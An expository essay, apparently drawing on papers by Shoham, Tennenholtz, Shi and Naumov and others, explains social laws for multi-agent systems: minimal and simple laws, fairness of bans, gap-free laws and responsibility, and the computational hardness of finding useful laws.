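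A law's simplicity depends on how much an agent has to notice to obey it. Two of an agent's states belong to the same group if the law lets the agent do exactly the same things in both. One law is simpler than another if it merges some of the other law's groups and splits none, and a useful law is simple if no useful law is simpler. The clockwise law has one group, because the robot does the same thing everywhere. The look-behind law has three, one for each row of the table above, and a robot with a broken rear sensor cannot tell which group its current state belongs to.

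Simple laws suit agents with poor or unreliable sensors, and they are probably shorter and quicker to learn. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give the example of a country road where drivers may overtake if nobody is coming the other way. At night, with bad headlamps, it may be better to forbid overtaking altogether. A simpler law doesn't have to be stricter, though, since a law that permits something everywhere is as easy to follow as one that forbids it everywhere.

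On the ring, no law is both minimal and simple. Any useful law with more than one group can be simplified to the clockwise law. Any useful law with only one group prescribes the same single move everywhere, so the designer can relax it for robots with enough empty stations around them. The designer therefore has to choose between flexibility and independence from sensors.

On the grid, a law can avoid needless restriction while requiring each robot to know only its own position. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove this for a law closely related to the one for robots without sensors. Up to 4(n − 1) robots start on the border. They move right along the bottom row, cross the grid by moving up or left, and return along the top row and the left-hand column. If the law also let robots on the top row move right, they could collide with robots moving left behind them. Allowing any other additional move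 could cause similar collisions.

Minimality treats a collision that would happen once in a million steps the same as one that would happen every time. *Non-Deterministic Social Laws* criticises the standard theory for applying laws even where the probability of a conflict is acceptably small. On the ring, for example, the look-behind law forbids a robot to stay when another is directly behind it, even if the other robot almost never moves. This law is minimal, but a designer who accepts a small risk could lift that ban.

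Another approach is to use more than one law. A strict law may leave an agent without any plan for its goal, even though a plan exists. *Flexible Social Laws* (Briggs and Cook, 1995) therefore lets agents try laws that range from strict to lenient. The agents keep most of the savings in communication and planning time, except in the worst case, but their plans may no longer be the best available.

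### Can more freedom lead to worse plans?

An agent with more options has more to search through, and some of the new options are bad. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz raise this objection themselves, writing that enlarging the set of strategies "is no panacea" because it usually adds more complex and less efficient behaviour. A robot on the ring that could drive clockwise may now go back and forth as the stations behind it fill up and empty.

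They reply that a designer can relax the law while keeping the old strategies reliable. Always driving clockwise still works under the look-behind law and takes the same number of steps as before. A robot confused by the extra options can ignore them. They concede that some systems need little flexibility, and that a designer may then prefer to leave agents almost no choice.

The reply is convincing about an agent's own plan, but less so if the agents' use of their new freedom slows everybody down. In Braess's paradox, the test case in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), adding road capacity makes congestion worse because each driver chooses the route that is best for themselves.

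A standard textbook version has 4,000 drivers and two routes. Each route consists of a narrow road, which takes x/100 minutes if x cars use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers divide equally between the routes, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If the city lifts a ban on an instant shortcut that connects the two narrow roads, every driver takes both narrow roads, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better by switching to a wide road, because that trip would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

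However, the shortcut improves what a driver can guarantee. Without it, all 4,000 drivers might choose the same route, which would then take 85 minutes. With it, a driver who takes both narrow roads never needs more than 80. So a designer who considers only guarantees, as in Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's definition, has reason to lift the ban, although in practice every trip would take 15 minutes longer. A designer who wants 65-minute trips has to make that a goal of the law. Closing the shortcut would still not be enough to meet that goal, because nothing would force the drivers to divide equally between the routes.

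### The fewest bans may all hit one agent

Minimality does not determine how a law should distribute its bans. The factories illustrate this because all their minimal laws can be counted. The count below is deduced from Shi and Naumov's definitions, which require only that a law be safe.

A useful law must bar at least one factory on each day. If it bars two or three on the same day, the government can lift a ban, so a minimal law bars exactly one. With three choices for each of three days, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 minimal useful laws. All of them have three bans, the fewest possible, but they treat the factories very differently:

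| How many days each factory loses | Number of laws | Lawful outcomes under each law |
|---|---|---|
| one each | 6 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| two, one and none | 18 | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 |
| three, none and none | 3 | 0 × 3 × 3 = 0 |

L1 is one of the six even-handed laws. The three laws in the last row shut one factory out completely, yet they rank as well as L1 by number of bans. A designer who picked one of the 27 laws at random would have a less than one-in-four chance of getting an even-handed one.

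If each factory must be able to dump at some point in the cycle, those three laws are no longer useful and 24 minimal laws remain. If each must have at least two days to choose from, only the six even-handed laws remain. So the remedy is to state what every agent is entitled to. The fairness in Shi and Naumov's model does not help here, because each factory's dumping is a separate action.

A minimal law does not necessarily have the fewest bans. Suppose two robots must not both enter a narrow corridor. The first has one way in, while the second can enter from the north or the south. Keeping the first robot out takes one ban, and keeping the second out takes two. Both laws are minimal, but a designer who counts bans would always keep the first robot out, just because the second has two entrances. Finding a law with the fewest bans is also hard in general, as a later section explains.

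Some bans may also burden agents more than others. For example, a ban on overtaking burdens drivers less than a law that makes them always drive slowly. Shi and Naumov mention that their method can account for these differences by giving each action a weight. However, this can make the distribution of bans less even. If each lost day has a weight of 1 for factory a and 2 for the others, the useful law with the lowest total weight bars factory a on all three days. Its total weight is 3, compared with 5 for L1.

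It is safer to start from a law that already treats everyone acceptably and then lift bans. Shi and Naumov recommend working from an existing law because whatever it permitted remains permitted. L0 leaves each factory one day, so every law that results from lifting its bans leaves each factory at least that day. Depending on which ban the government lifts for each day, it can arrive at 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 27 minimal laws, but only two of those eight are even-handed.

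If there is no law yet, the designer can look at what agents already do. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2012) argue that people are more likely to accept a law if it changes the existing situation as little as possible. On this view, the government should first consider barring each factory from dumping on a day when it rarely does so anyway.

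## Can a law be enough if it leaves some danger?

L1 stops being useful if the government lifts any of its three bans, but Shi and Naumov ask whether the remaining law can still be good enough. Lifting the ban on factory c leaves L2, which only forbids factory a from dumping on day 1 and factory b from dumping on day 2. If every factory dumps on day 3, the fish die and no factory has broken the law. But factory c can prevent this by itself. If it dumps on day 1, the fish survive as long as factory a obeys the law, and if it dumps on day 2, they survive as long as factory b does.

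L2 therefore allows the harm to happen, but somebody is always responsible if it does. When something bad happens and nobody is responsible, this is usually called a "responsibility gap". Shi and Naumov call a law like L2 gap-free because it leaves no such gap.

### Safe actions and two kinds of responsibility

An action is safe for an agent if no prohibited outcome can occur when the agent takes it, whatever the others do. Without a law, none of the factories has a safe action, because the other two can always pick the same day. A law can create safe actions by restricting the other agents. Under a law L, an action d of agent a is safe if

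d ∉ L, and L ∩ S(δ) ≠ ∅ for every δ in P in which a does d.

As before, P is the set of prohibited outcomes and S(δ) is the set of actions in outcome δ. The law allows the agent to do d, and every prohibited outcome in which the agent does d also contains a banned action. So if the agent does d, a prohibited outcome can occur only if another agent breaks the law.

An agent can be responsible for a prohibited outcome in two ways:

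- It is legally responsible if it took a banned action.
- It is counterfactually responsible if nobody took a banned action but this agent had a safe action under the law.

Counterfactual responsibility arises only when everyone obeys the law. If one agent breaks it, an agent that relied on the others to obey does not share the blame.

Shi and Naumov prove that a law is gap-free if and only if it is useful or gives at least one agent a safe action. Suppose a law meets this condition and a prohibited outcome occurs. If some agent broke the law, that agent is legally responsible. If nobody did, the law is not useful, so it must give some agent a safe action. That agent is counterfactually responsible, because taking that action would have prevented the outcome. Conversely, if a law is not useful, some prohibited outcome contains no banned action, so nobody is legally responsible for it. If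 no agent has a safe action either, nobody is counterfactually responsible, and the law leaves a gap.

One safe action is enough for the whole game because it prevents every prohibited outcome that could occur without anyone breaking the law. The government can therefore lift another ban. L3 only bans factory a from dumping on day 1. Day 1 is then safe for b and c, since all three factories can dump that day only if a breaks the law. If everyone dumps on day 2 or day 3, b and c are counterfactually responsible. Factory a is not, because whichever of those two days it chooses, the other two might dump on the same day.

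If the government lifts this last ban too, the factories can all pick the same day without breaking a law, and none has a day that is sure to be safe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a technical report on AI agents that work across organisations, warns of the same problem in practice, where some harms result from many individually reasonable actions and there is "no decisive contributor" from whom a victim could seek redress.

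### What each law leaves open

The table shows what can happen under each law if everyone obeys it.

| Law | Bans | Lawful outcomes | Prohibited outcomes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| L1 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| L2 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| L3 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| No law | 0 | 27 | 3 |

The next table shows who is responsible if all three factories dump on the same day, lawfully or not.

| Law | All on day 1 | All on day 2 | All on day 3 |
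|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | a and c, legally | a and b, legally | b and c, legally |
| L1 | a, legally | b, legally | c, legally |
| L2 | a, legally | b, legally | a, b and c, counterfactually |
| L3 | a, legally | b and c, counterfactually | b and c, counterfactually |
| No law | nobody | nobody | nobody |

Shi and Naumov name only factory c as responsible for day 3 under L2, but by their own definition a and b are responsible too. Day 2 is safe for a because b may not dump then, and day 1 is safe for b because a may not dump then.

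A useful law stays useful when bans are added, but extra bans can open a gap in a gap-free law. For example, L3 bars only factory a from dumping on day 1, which makes that day safe for b and c. If the law also bars b and c from dumping on day 1, they lose that safe day. Days 2 and 3 are not safe for anyone, because no factory has to avoid them.

### Why a designer might accept some danger

Shi and Naumov defend gap-free laws mainly because such laws leave room for negotiation. A law should be stable, but a factory's production changes, so an agreement may suit the factories better than a fixed rule. Under L1, factory c may not dump on day 3 even if factory a has promised to dump on day 2 this time. Under L2, c can dump on day 3 whenever one of the others agrees not to. If the talks fail, or the factories cannot communicate, c still has two safe days. Shi and Naumov expect agreement to be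 especially hard where different types of agents mix, as when self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, so a fallback that needs no agreement is valuable there.

Gap-free laws can also permit more of the harmless outcomes. Of the 24 outcomes in which the fish survive, L1 permits 8, L2 permits 11 and L3 permits 16.

In matching pennies, the two agents must not make the same choice. A useful law with separate actions for each agent needs two bans, which fix what both agents do. A gap-free law needs only one ban. If agent 1 may not choose heads, it must choose tails, so heads is safe for agent 2. Agent 2 may still choose tails, but that produces the prohibited outcome, so this freedom benefits agent 2 only if it wants that outcome. The case for gap-free laws is stronger in the factory example, where many of the extra options are harmless.

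### Does responsibility prevent the harm?

If each factory picks one of its lawful days at random, L3 does not reduce the danger to the fish. The fish die in 2 of 18 equally likely outcomes under L3 and in 3 of 27 without a law, a one-in-nine chance in both cases. Under L2, the chance is one in twelve. Almost all the protection has to come from factories that know their safe days and use them, or that reach an agreement.

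Agents in the model have no reason to prevent the undesirable outcome. The model contains no payoffs, so being responsible has no consequences for them. If factory b would lose money by dumping on day 1, it may well risk dumping on day 2 instead. The government could fine factories that are counterfactually responsible, but it would then be punishing factories that broke no rule. This is hard to reconcile with the maxim Shi and Naumov start from, that everything the law does not forbid is allowed. They describe counterfactual responsibility as usually a form of moral responsibility, so they could reply that it calls for blame rather than punishment, but blame only influences agents that care about it.

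Identifying a factory as responsible also doesn't bring back the fish. Responsibility is more useful when the responsible party can repair the damage or pay for it. A designer who cannot accept the harm even once needs a useful law.

The agents in the model act only once, so the model doesn't include the negotiation that is meant to justify gap-free laws. It also doesn't include anything the factories might learn over several cycles, such as that factory b never uses its safe day.

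Finally, a safe action is safe only if the other agents obey the law. Under L3, if b and c both choose their safe action, they dump on day 1. If factory a breaks the law and dumps that day too, the fish die. Factory a is legally responsible, but b and c made its violation more dangerous by both choosing day 1.

### When two agents can each prevent the harm

Under L3, factories b and c can each save the fish alone, so each may wait for the other to do it. This risk is an inference from the example, and Shi and Naumov do not pursue it. Suppose dumping on day 1 is inconvenient for both. If each expects the other to dump on day 1, each may choose whichever of the other days it prefers. If both do so, neither dumps on day 1, and the fish die if all three factories dump on the same day.

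Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define diffusion of responsibility as several agents being responsible for the same outcome. They consider it a defect because it often leads to a "circle of blame" and to the bystander effect, in which people who see something bad happening leave it to others to intervene.

The government could make one factory responsible by adding a ban so that neither a nor b may dump on day 1. Only c then has a safe day, so c alone is responsible for any lawful death of the fish. But if the factories pick lawful days at random, the fish now die in 2 of 12 outcomes, or one in six, which is worse than with no law. A law that makes it clearer whom to blame can therefore make the harm more likely. L1 prevents all lawful deaths and leaves exactly one factory responsible for each unlawful one, but it allows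 the factories less freedom.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, see shared responsibility as an advantage. They want at least k agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome, a property they call peer k-oversight. In their example, six factories dump one after another into three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and the fish in a lake die only if all four factories on its shore dump there. One AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Each agent can send its three loads to three different lakes, so that no lake can receive more than three loads. Either agent can therefore prevent the harm alone, and if fish die, both are responsible. They argue that the agents act as a safety net for each other and that this protects against one rogue agent.

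Whether a second responsible agent helps depends on how agents fail. If b and c each overlook their safe day one time in ten, independently, both overlook it one time in a hundred. If each becomes careless because the other is there, the second agent adds much less protection and may make things worse. The results of Mohsen and Naumov and of Jiang and Naumov are mathematical, so they do not show which case is more common among real agents.

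### What does "could have done otherwise" mean?

Counterfactual responsibility is based on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, the principle was a standard assumption in Greek, medieval and early modern thought, and philosophers on both sides of the debate about determinism usually took it for granted until about fifty years ago.

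Papers on artificial agents often cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, but his 1969 article presented counterexamples to it. In a typical case, a man decides on his own to do something, unaware that somebody else would have made him do it if he had hesitated. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because nobody interfered. Philosophers still dispute such cases. As Cohen explains in *Fischer’s Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, some defenders of the principle reply that a case begs the question if it relies on determinism to remove the man's alternatives. They deny that anyone is responsible in a deterministic world, so a critic cannot simply assume that the man is.

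If Frankfurt is right, an agent can be responsible even without a safe action, and the formal definition will wrongly count some cases as gaps. The definition also departs from the principle in two ways. The principle states only a necessary condition for responsibility, while Shi and Naumov treat having had a safe action as sufficient once everyone has obeyed the law and the harm has occurred. They also require that the agent could have guaranteed a good outcome, whatever the other law-abiding agents did.

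This demand for a guarantee creates the gap in the factory example. Suppose there is no law and all three factories dump on day 1. Given what the other two did, each factory could have saved the fish by picking day 2. If that counts as "could have done otherwise", all three are responsible and there is no gap, with or without a law.

A good argument supports the stricter reading, though. The factories choose at the same time, so none of them could have known that day 2 would be safe. Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, gives the example of two election candidates who draw straws after a tie. The loser could have pulled the long straw, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for losing, because he had no way of knowing which straw to pull.

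Other definitions of responsibility do not require a guarantee of safety. An agent is responsible for "seeing to it" that harm occurs if its own action made the harm unavoidable. An agent has best-effort responsibility if it did not take the action with the best chance of avoiding the harm. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate this with three people who vote by majority on whether to kill a cat. If all three vote to kill it, no single vote made its death certain, and none of them could have saved it alone. But each could have made a better effort by voting to spare it.

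Without a law, neither definition closes the gap for the factories. No factory can make the death of the fish certain by its own choice of day, and no day is a better choice than another if a factory knows nothing about the others' plans. But under L3, day 1 is clearly the best effort for b and c, so these two factories are responsible under both the best-effort definition and Shi and Naumov's.

### Other ways to close the gap

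One alternative is to hold groups responsible, since without a law, any two factories could have saved the fish by agreeing to use different days. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) object that group responsibility spreads the blame among the members and can again lead to a circle of blame. They prefer to ask who is responsible for nobody being responsible. For example, a conference reviewer who fails to review a paper is responsible for that failure, but if the paper never had a reviewer, the chair is responsible for that gap. Similarly, one could hold the local government responsible for leaving the factories without a law.

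Another way to close the gap is to have the agents choose in a fixed order, with each knowing the earlier choices. Jiang and Naumov give the example of give-way signs. If factory a chooses its day first, b and c can each avoid the harm by choosing a different day, so both are responsible if the fish die. If a and b choose at the same time and c chooses afterwards, only c is responsible. This order closes the gap without bans or diffusion, but c has to learn what the others have chosen, which L3 does not require.

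Fixing who decides first does not always help, however. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. In an example from Jiang and Naumov's article on diffusion, the board refuses to help a prisoner who later turns out to be innocent. Neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed his survival, whoever decided first. A law could close this gap just by forbidding the board to refuse. The governor could then save the prisoner by granting clemency, but the board would have nothing left to decide.

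Researchers debate how much power a gap-free system must give to one agent. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that when agents have perfect information, a decision procedure is gap-free exactly if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which there is always some step where one agent can settle the decision either way. Jiang and Naumov stress that results of this kind hold only for particular classes of procedures. For example, L2 needs no such dictator, since any factory can save the fish on its own but none can kill them on its own.

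### When the responsible agent is a machine

Shi and Naumov present gap-free laws as a way to address the worry about responsibility gaps in AI ethics, but that worry is partly about a different problem. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for learning machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, so that no human can be responsible for it, and Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. "Fatalists" think nobody can close this gap, while "deflationists" think existing institutions can cope with it. Others have proposed new forms of responsibility, such as a forward-looking responsibility to correct faults.

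A gap-free law always identifies an agent in the game, but that agent may be a program that cannot pay compensation or feel blame, so somebody has to answer for it. Shi's *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) compares this to crimes by young children, where the responsibility of their guardians also matters. Jiang and Naumov suggest that for now, responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. This would also affect the diffusion under L3, because a company that owned both factory b and factory c would answer for both and could not leave the safe day to anyone else.

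## How hard is it to compute a useful law?

Checking whether a law is useful for the three factories is quick, but finding a useful law is harder. The factories have nine dumping actions in total, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of bans. With 50 actions there would be more than 10¹⁵, too many to try one by one.

A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a quick method for solving it would yield quick methods for solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a quick solution method.

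### From a logic puzzle to a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved in 1995 that finding a useful law is NP-complete in their model, where a law is useful if agents can get from any focal state to any other. A proposed law is quick to check. The designer works backwards from a focal state, repeatedly marking the states in which some lawful action is sure to lead to a marked state. The law is useful if this marks all the other focal states, whichever focal state the designer starts from.

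To prove that finding a law is hard, they turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete, into a problem about laws. The puzzle consists of clauses with three options each, and one has to make each variable true or false so that every clause has at least one true option. Here is an instance with two clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not-x or not-y or not-z)

The corresponding agent has three states and an action for each option. An action moves the agent on only if the law bans the opposite action in every state:

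| State | Action | Next state | Works only if the law bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 2 | not-x |
| 1 | y | 2 | not-y |
| 1 | z | 2 | not-z |
| 2 | not-x | 3 | x |
| 2 | not-y | 3 | y |
| 2 | not-z | 3 | z |

x is like opening a gate, and not-x is like closing it. Opening the gate gets an agent through only if no other agent is allowed to close it. Another action always returns the agent to state 1. The focal states are 1 and 3, so a useful law must guarantee the agent a way through both clauses.

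Suppose the law bans the actions not-x and y. In state 1 the agent takes action x, which works because not-x is illegal. In state 2 it takes action not-y, which works because y is illegal. The law is therefore useful, and it matches a solution of the puzzle in which x is true and y is false. Any other solution also gives a useful law, which bans the actions that stand for false options.

Conversely, any useful law gives a solution. The agent's plan contains a working action for each clause, and the plan can't rely on both x and not-x, because each works only if the other is illegal. The designer can therefore make every option in the plan true without contradiction. The same argument holds with more clauses, which only lengthen the chain of states, so a quick method for finding useful laws would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

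This result concerns the worst case, and people found the keep-right law without a long search. But if the search time grows exponentially, a designer can handle only small systems, even with a long time to work on the law before the agents start. Galimullin and Kuijer showed that the problem remains NP-complete when the bans have much richer conditions, written in ATL.

### When is the search quick?

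Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for restrictions that would make the problem easier. They first assumed that each state has few transitions that could change it, at most on the order of log n for an agent with n states. This alone doesn't help, since the agent built from the puzzle already has only a few transitions in each state. The problem becomes polynomial, and so quick in the sense above, if three more conditions hold:

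1. The number of focal states is at most a fixed constant.
2. Between any two focal states there is a deterministic plan, which always passes through the same sequence of states.
3. Between any two focal states there is a short plan, of at most about log n / log log n steps.

The limit in the third condition keeps the number of paths small. For example, suppose an agent has 65,536 (2¹⁶) states. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so a plan has about 16 / 4 = 4 steps with 16 options each. There are then 16⁴ = 65,536 paths, no more than the number of states. The designer can list all the paths between each pair of focal states, along with the bans each path needs, and look for a combination without contradictions.

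A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. Two focal states require a path in each direction, so there may be 65,536² combinations, or about four billion. Three focal states require six paths, which raises the number to about 10²⁹.

If the designer drops any of the three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again. Without the third condition, the chain of clauses above is a hard case, because it has only two focal states but needs a step for every clause. Without the first, one can arrange the clauses as a shallow tree and make every branch end in a focal state. Without the second, a single action with an unpredictable result can send the agent down any branch, so its plan must cover every clause.

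Shoham and Tennenholtz expect the conditions to be reasonable in some applications but do not claim that they usually hold. Their own grid robots don't meet the conditions. On a 100 by 100 grid, every point can be a destination, and a trip from corner to corner takes 198 steps. The third condition would allow about four, up to a constant factor. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed the traffic laws for the grid by hand.

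They also found that the problem is polynomial for modular agents, whose state consists of separate components, such as a robot's location, its orientation and the position of its arm. An agent with n states has about log n components, each with a constant number of possible values, and only a constant number of laws can affect any particular change in a component. For example, a traffic law may affect where the robot ends up, but a law about closing windows does not. There are therefore few enough possible laws to try them all. An agent with 16 components of two values each has n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states. If two possible bans matter for each component, there are 32 bans and 2³² possible laws, which is n².

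### Useful laws as hitting sets

In the one-shot games of Shi and Naumov, finding a useful law is trivial because the total ban is always useful. Finding one with as few bans as possible is difficult. Their test for usefulness is that every prohibited outcome must contain a banned action, which makes this the well-known problem of finding a smallest hitting set. Given some groups of items, a hitting set includes at least one item from each group. Here the items are actions and each group contains the actions of one prohibited outcome, so the useful laws are exactly the hitting sets.

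For the factories, the items are the nine dumping actions, and there are three groups:

- {a on day 1, b on day 1, c on day 1}
- {a on day 2, b on day 2, c on day 2}
- {a on day 3, b on day 3, c on day 3}

L1 takes one action from each group, which is the fewest possible.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. For any collection of groups with at most k items each, Shi and Naumov construct a game with k agents, each of whom can choose any of the items as an action. Each group becomes one prohibited outcome, in which some agents take the same action if the group has fewer than k items. The smallest useful law in this game is the smallest hitting set, so the two are equally hard to find. The hitting set problem has been known to be NP-complete since 1972.

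### How close can a quick method get?

Because of this equivalence, a designer can use existing methods for hitting sets. Some of these are fast and guarantee at most |A| times the smallest possible number of bans, where |A| is the number of agents. The simplest method repeatedly picks a prohibited outcome that contains no banned action and bans every action in it, until no such outcome is left. The outcomes it picks have no actions in common, so any useful law needs a separate ban for each. The method uses at most |A| bans for each, so its total is at most |A| times the minimum.

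On the factory example, this method picks all three prohibited outcomes in turn and bans all nine actions. That is three times the minimum, the worst result the guarantee allows. The designer can then lift unnecessary bans until only three are left.

If the designer starts from an existing law, Shi and Naumov apply the same methods only to its bans. Under L0, each prohibited outcome contains just two banned actions, so the resulting law is guaranteed to be at most twice the minimum, rather than three times. But the minimum is now the smallest law that the designer can reach by lifting bans. In the example of the two robots and the corridor, lifting bans cannot turn the two-ban law into the one-ban law.

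Shi and Naumov also show that a much better guarantee is unlikely. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, then for two or more agents it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to guarantee a factor of |A| − ε for any fixed ε above zero. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and nobody has proved it. It concerns puzzles in which each clue links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the clues can be true together from puzzles in which hardly any can. A 2005 result on hitting sets by Irit Dinur and colleagues gives a slightly weaker bound of |A| − 1 − ε for three or more agents without relying on the conjecture.

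The guarantee is fairly good for three agents. If the smallest useful law has ten bans, a quick method finds a useful law with at most 30. If the conjecture is true, no quick method can always stay within 2.9 times the minimum. For 100 agents, the guarantee allows 1,000 bans when ten would be enough. If each agent has ten actions, 1,000 bans would prohibit every action, so the guarantee is worthless.

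But designers with 100 agents can often do better. A greedy method bans, at each step, the action that occurs in the most prohibited outcomes not yet covered by a ban. Vašek Chvátal's 1979 analysis implies that this method needs at most 1 + ln m times the minimum number of bans, where m is the number of prohibited outcomes. With 1,000 prohibited outcomes, the factor is below 8, however many agents there are. This is consistent with the hardness bound for 100 agents, which can only matter in games with more than about 10⁴³ prohibited outcomes. For three agents, the greedy guarantee is worse than a factor of three with eight or more prohibited outcomes.

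Large numbers of prohibited outcomes arise because an outcome lists what every agent does. If two of 100 robots collide, the other 98 may be doing anything, so with two actions each, a single collision makes 2⁹⁸ prohibited outcomes. Listing only the two actions that cause the collision is better. If all the harms are collisions between two robots, and every robot can also wait without causing one, each group contains two actions and the guarantee is a factor of two, even for 100 robots. This follows from the hitting-set argument, although Shi and Naumov do not discuss it.

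The hardness proof also relies on agents sharing the same actions. When two agents have separate actions, a standard matching algorithm quickly finds a useful law with the fewest bans.

### Bounds for gap-free laws

A gap-free law can have fewer bans than a useful one, but the smallest gap-free law is about as hard to find. With three or more agents, Shi and Naumov prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee a gap-free law within a factor of |A| − 1 − ε of the smallest, again assuming the conjecture. Their method guarantees a factor of |A|.

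One safe action is enough to make a law gap-free, so the method picks an agent and an action to make safe. It looks only at the prohibited outcomes in which the agent takes that action, and bans other actions until each of these outcomes contains a banned one. It repeats this for every candidate pair of agent and action, and keeps the smallest law. For example, to make day 1 safe for factory b, the method only has to rule out the outcome in which all three factories dump on day 1. Banning factory a from dumping that day is enough, and this gives L3.

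To prove hardness, Shi and Naumov add an agent to an ordinary game. The new agent decides whether to start the game, and each original agent can now also stay out. If the new agent starts the game, the same outcomes are prohibited as in the original game. If it doesn't, the outcome is prohibited when all the others stay out or when exactly one of them acts. Staying out is therefore never safe, and neither is any original action. A law that bans only original actions can make only starting the game safe, and it does so exactly when it is useful in the original game. The bound is |A| − 1 because of the added agent.

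The guaranteed factor of |A| seems slightly larger than necessary. An outcome contains at most |A| − 1 actions besides the one that is supposed to be safe, so the method should guarantee a factor of |A| − 1, which would match the hardness bound. With two agents, it would find the smallest gap-free law.

### Why it can be hard to decide whether to lift one ban

In Shi and Naumov's model, it is easy to check whether a law is minimal, because the designer can test each ban separately. But Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that in their model, it is NP-hard to decide whether a law stays useful if the designer lifts a single ban. The results are compatible because the models differ in what an agent must be able to do and what it knows.

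A warehouse can illustrate the proof of Fitoussi and Tennenholtz. One robot has to fetch a part, and a second robot may either leave the shelves as they are or rearrange them into one of many layouts. The first robot gets the part at once if the shelves are left alone, but otherwise it has to search to find out which layout it faces. The second robot achieves its own goal either way.

A law against rearranging the shelves is useful. The designer can lift it only if the first robot has a search plan that works for every layout. Deciding whether such a plan exists is the "planning while learning" problem, which researchers already knew to be hard.

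Three features together cause the difficulty: agents have liveness goals, they act over many steps, and they lack information that continues to matter. Shi and Naumov's model has none of these features. In their model, lifting a ban can only make a prohibited outcome lawful, and the designer has a list of the prohibited outcomes.

The check is easy when agents have goals but act only once. If two agents have ten strategies each, the designer can go through all 100 combinations and see whether each agent still has a strategy that guarantees its goal. The check can also be easy over many steps. In the 1995 model, what can happen next depends only on the agent's own state, its action and the law, so the designer can work backwards from the goal. The warehouse is harder because the layout stays hidden while it affects everything the robot does, so the plan must also take into account what the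 robot will have learned by each point.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a quick method for the case where each agent's goal is to follow a fixed plan. The method starts without bans. It lets one agent follow its plan and tries every action the other agent could take in each state that other agent might have reached by then. It bans any action that would force the first agent off its plan. The agents then swap roles. The result is a minimal law, and the method doesn't have to search for plans because they are given.

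On the ring, if the fixed plan is to drive clockwise, the method produces a law similar to the look-behind law. However, the method guarantees only that agents can follow the original plans. A robot that gets a new goal has more freedom to pursue it, but is not guaranteed to achieve it.

Laws that demand little from agents can also be hard to find. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a useful law that lets each agent do the same things in every state, as the clockwise law does.

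### Weighing objectives against the cost of bans

A designer may have several objectives and be unable to afford all of them. Ågotnes and Wooldridge (2010), in *Optimal Social Laws*, therefore give each objective a value and each ban a cost. The objectives are logical formulas, and an optimal law is one with the greatest net benefit:

net benefit = total value of the objectives that the law achieves − total cost of its bans

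Suppose the government assigns a value of 10 to the fish surviving and 4 to factory c being free to dump on any day. Barring factory a or b from dumping for one day costs 2, and barring c for one day costs 1. Every factory must be allowed to dump on at least one day.

| Law | Value achieved | Cost of bans | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| L1 (each factory loses one day) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
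| c loses two days, a loses the third | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| a loses two days, b loses the third | 14 | 6 | 8 |

The last law is optimal, although its bans cost the most. Six laws are equally good, and each bars either a or b each day, but not the same one every day. If the fish were worth less than 6, having no bans would be best, even though the fish might die. An optimal law may therefore allow an outcome that a useful law would have to prevent.

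Ågotnes and Wooldridge solve such problems by integer linear programming, which means maximising a weighted sum of whole-number variables subject to linear inequalities. In the example, let F be 1 if the law ensures that the fish survive, and C be 1 if factory c keeps all its days. For each factory and day, a variable such as a₁ is 1 if the law bars factory a on day 1. All variables are 0 or 1, and the program is:

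maximise 10F + 4C − 2(a₁ + a₂ + a₃) − 2(b₁ + b₂ + b₃) − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

subject to

- F ≤ a₁ + b₁ + c₁, and likewise for days 2 and 3
- C ≤ 1 − c₁, and likewise for days 2 and 3
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 2, and likewise for b and c.

The first line allows F to be 1 only if the law bars at least one factory each day. The second sets C to 0 if the law bars factory c on any day, and the third ensures that every factory has at least one day when it is not barred.

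Integer linear programming is NP-hard, so this translation does not remove the difficulty. But companies use highly developed solvers for large problems of this kind, and a designer can use the same software. A designer can also search for laws with a planning program, as a later section describes.

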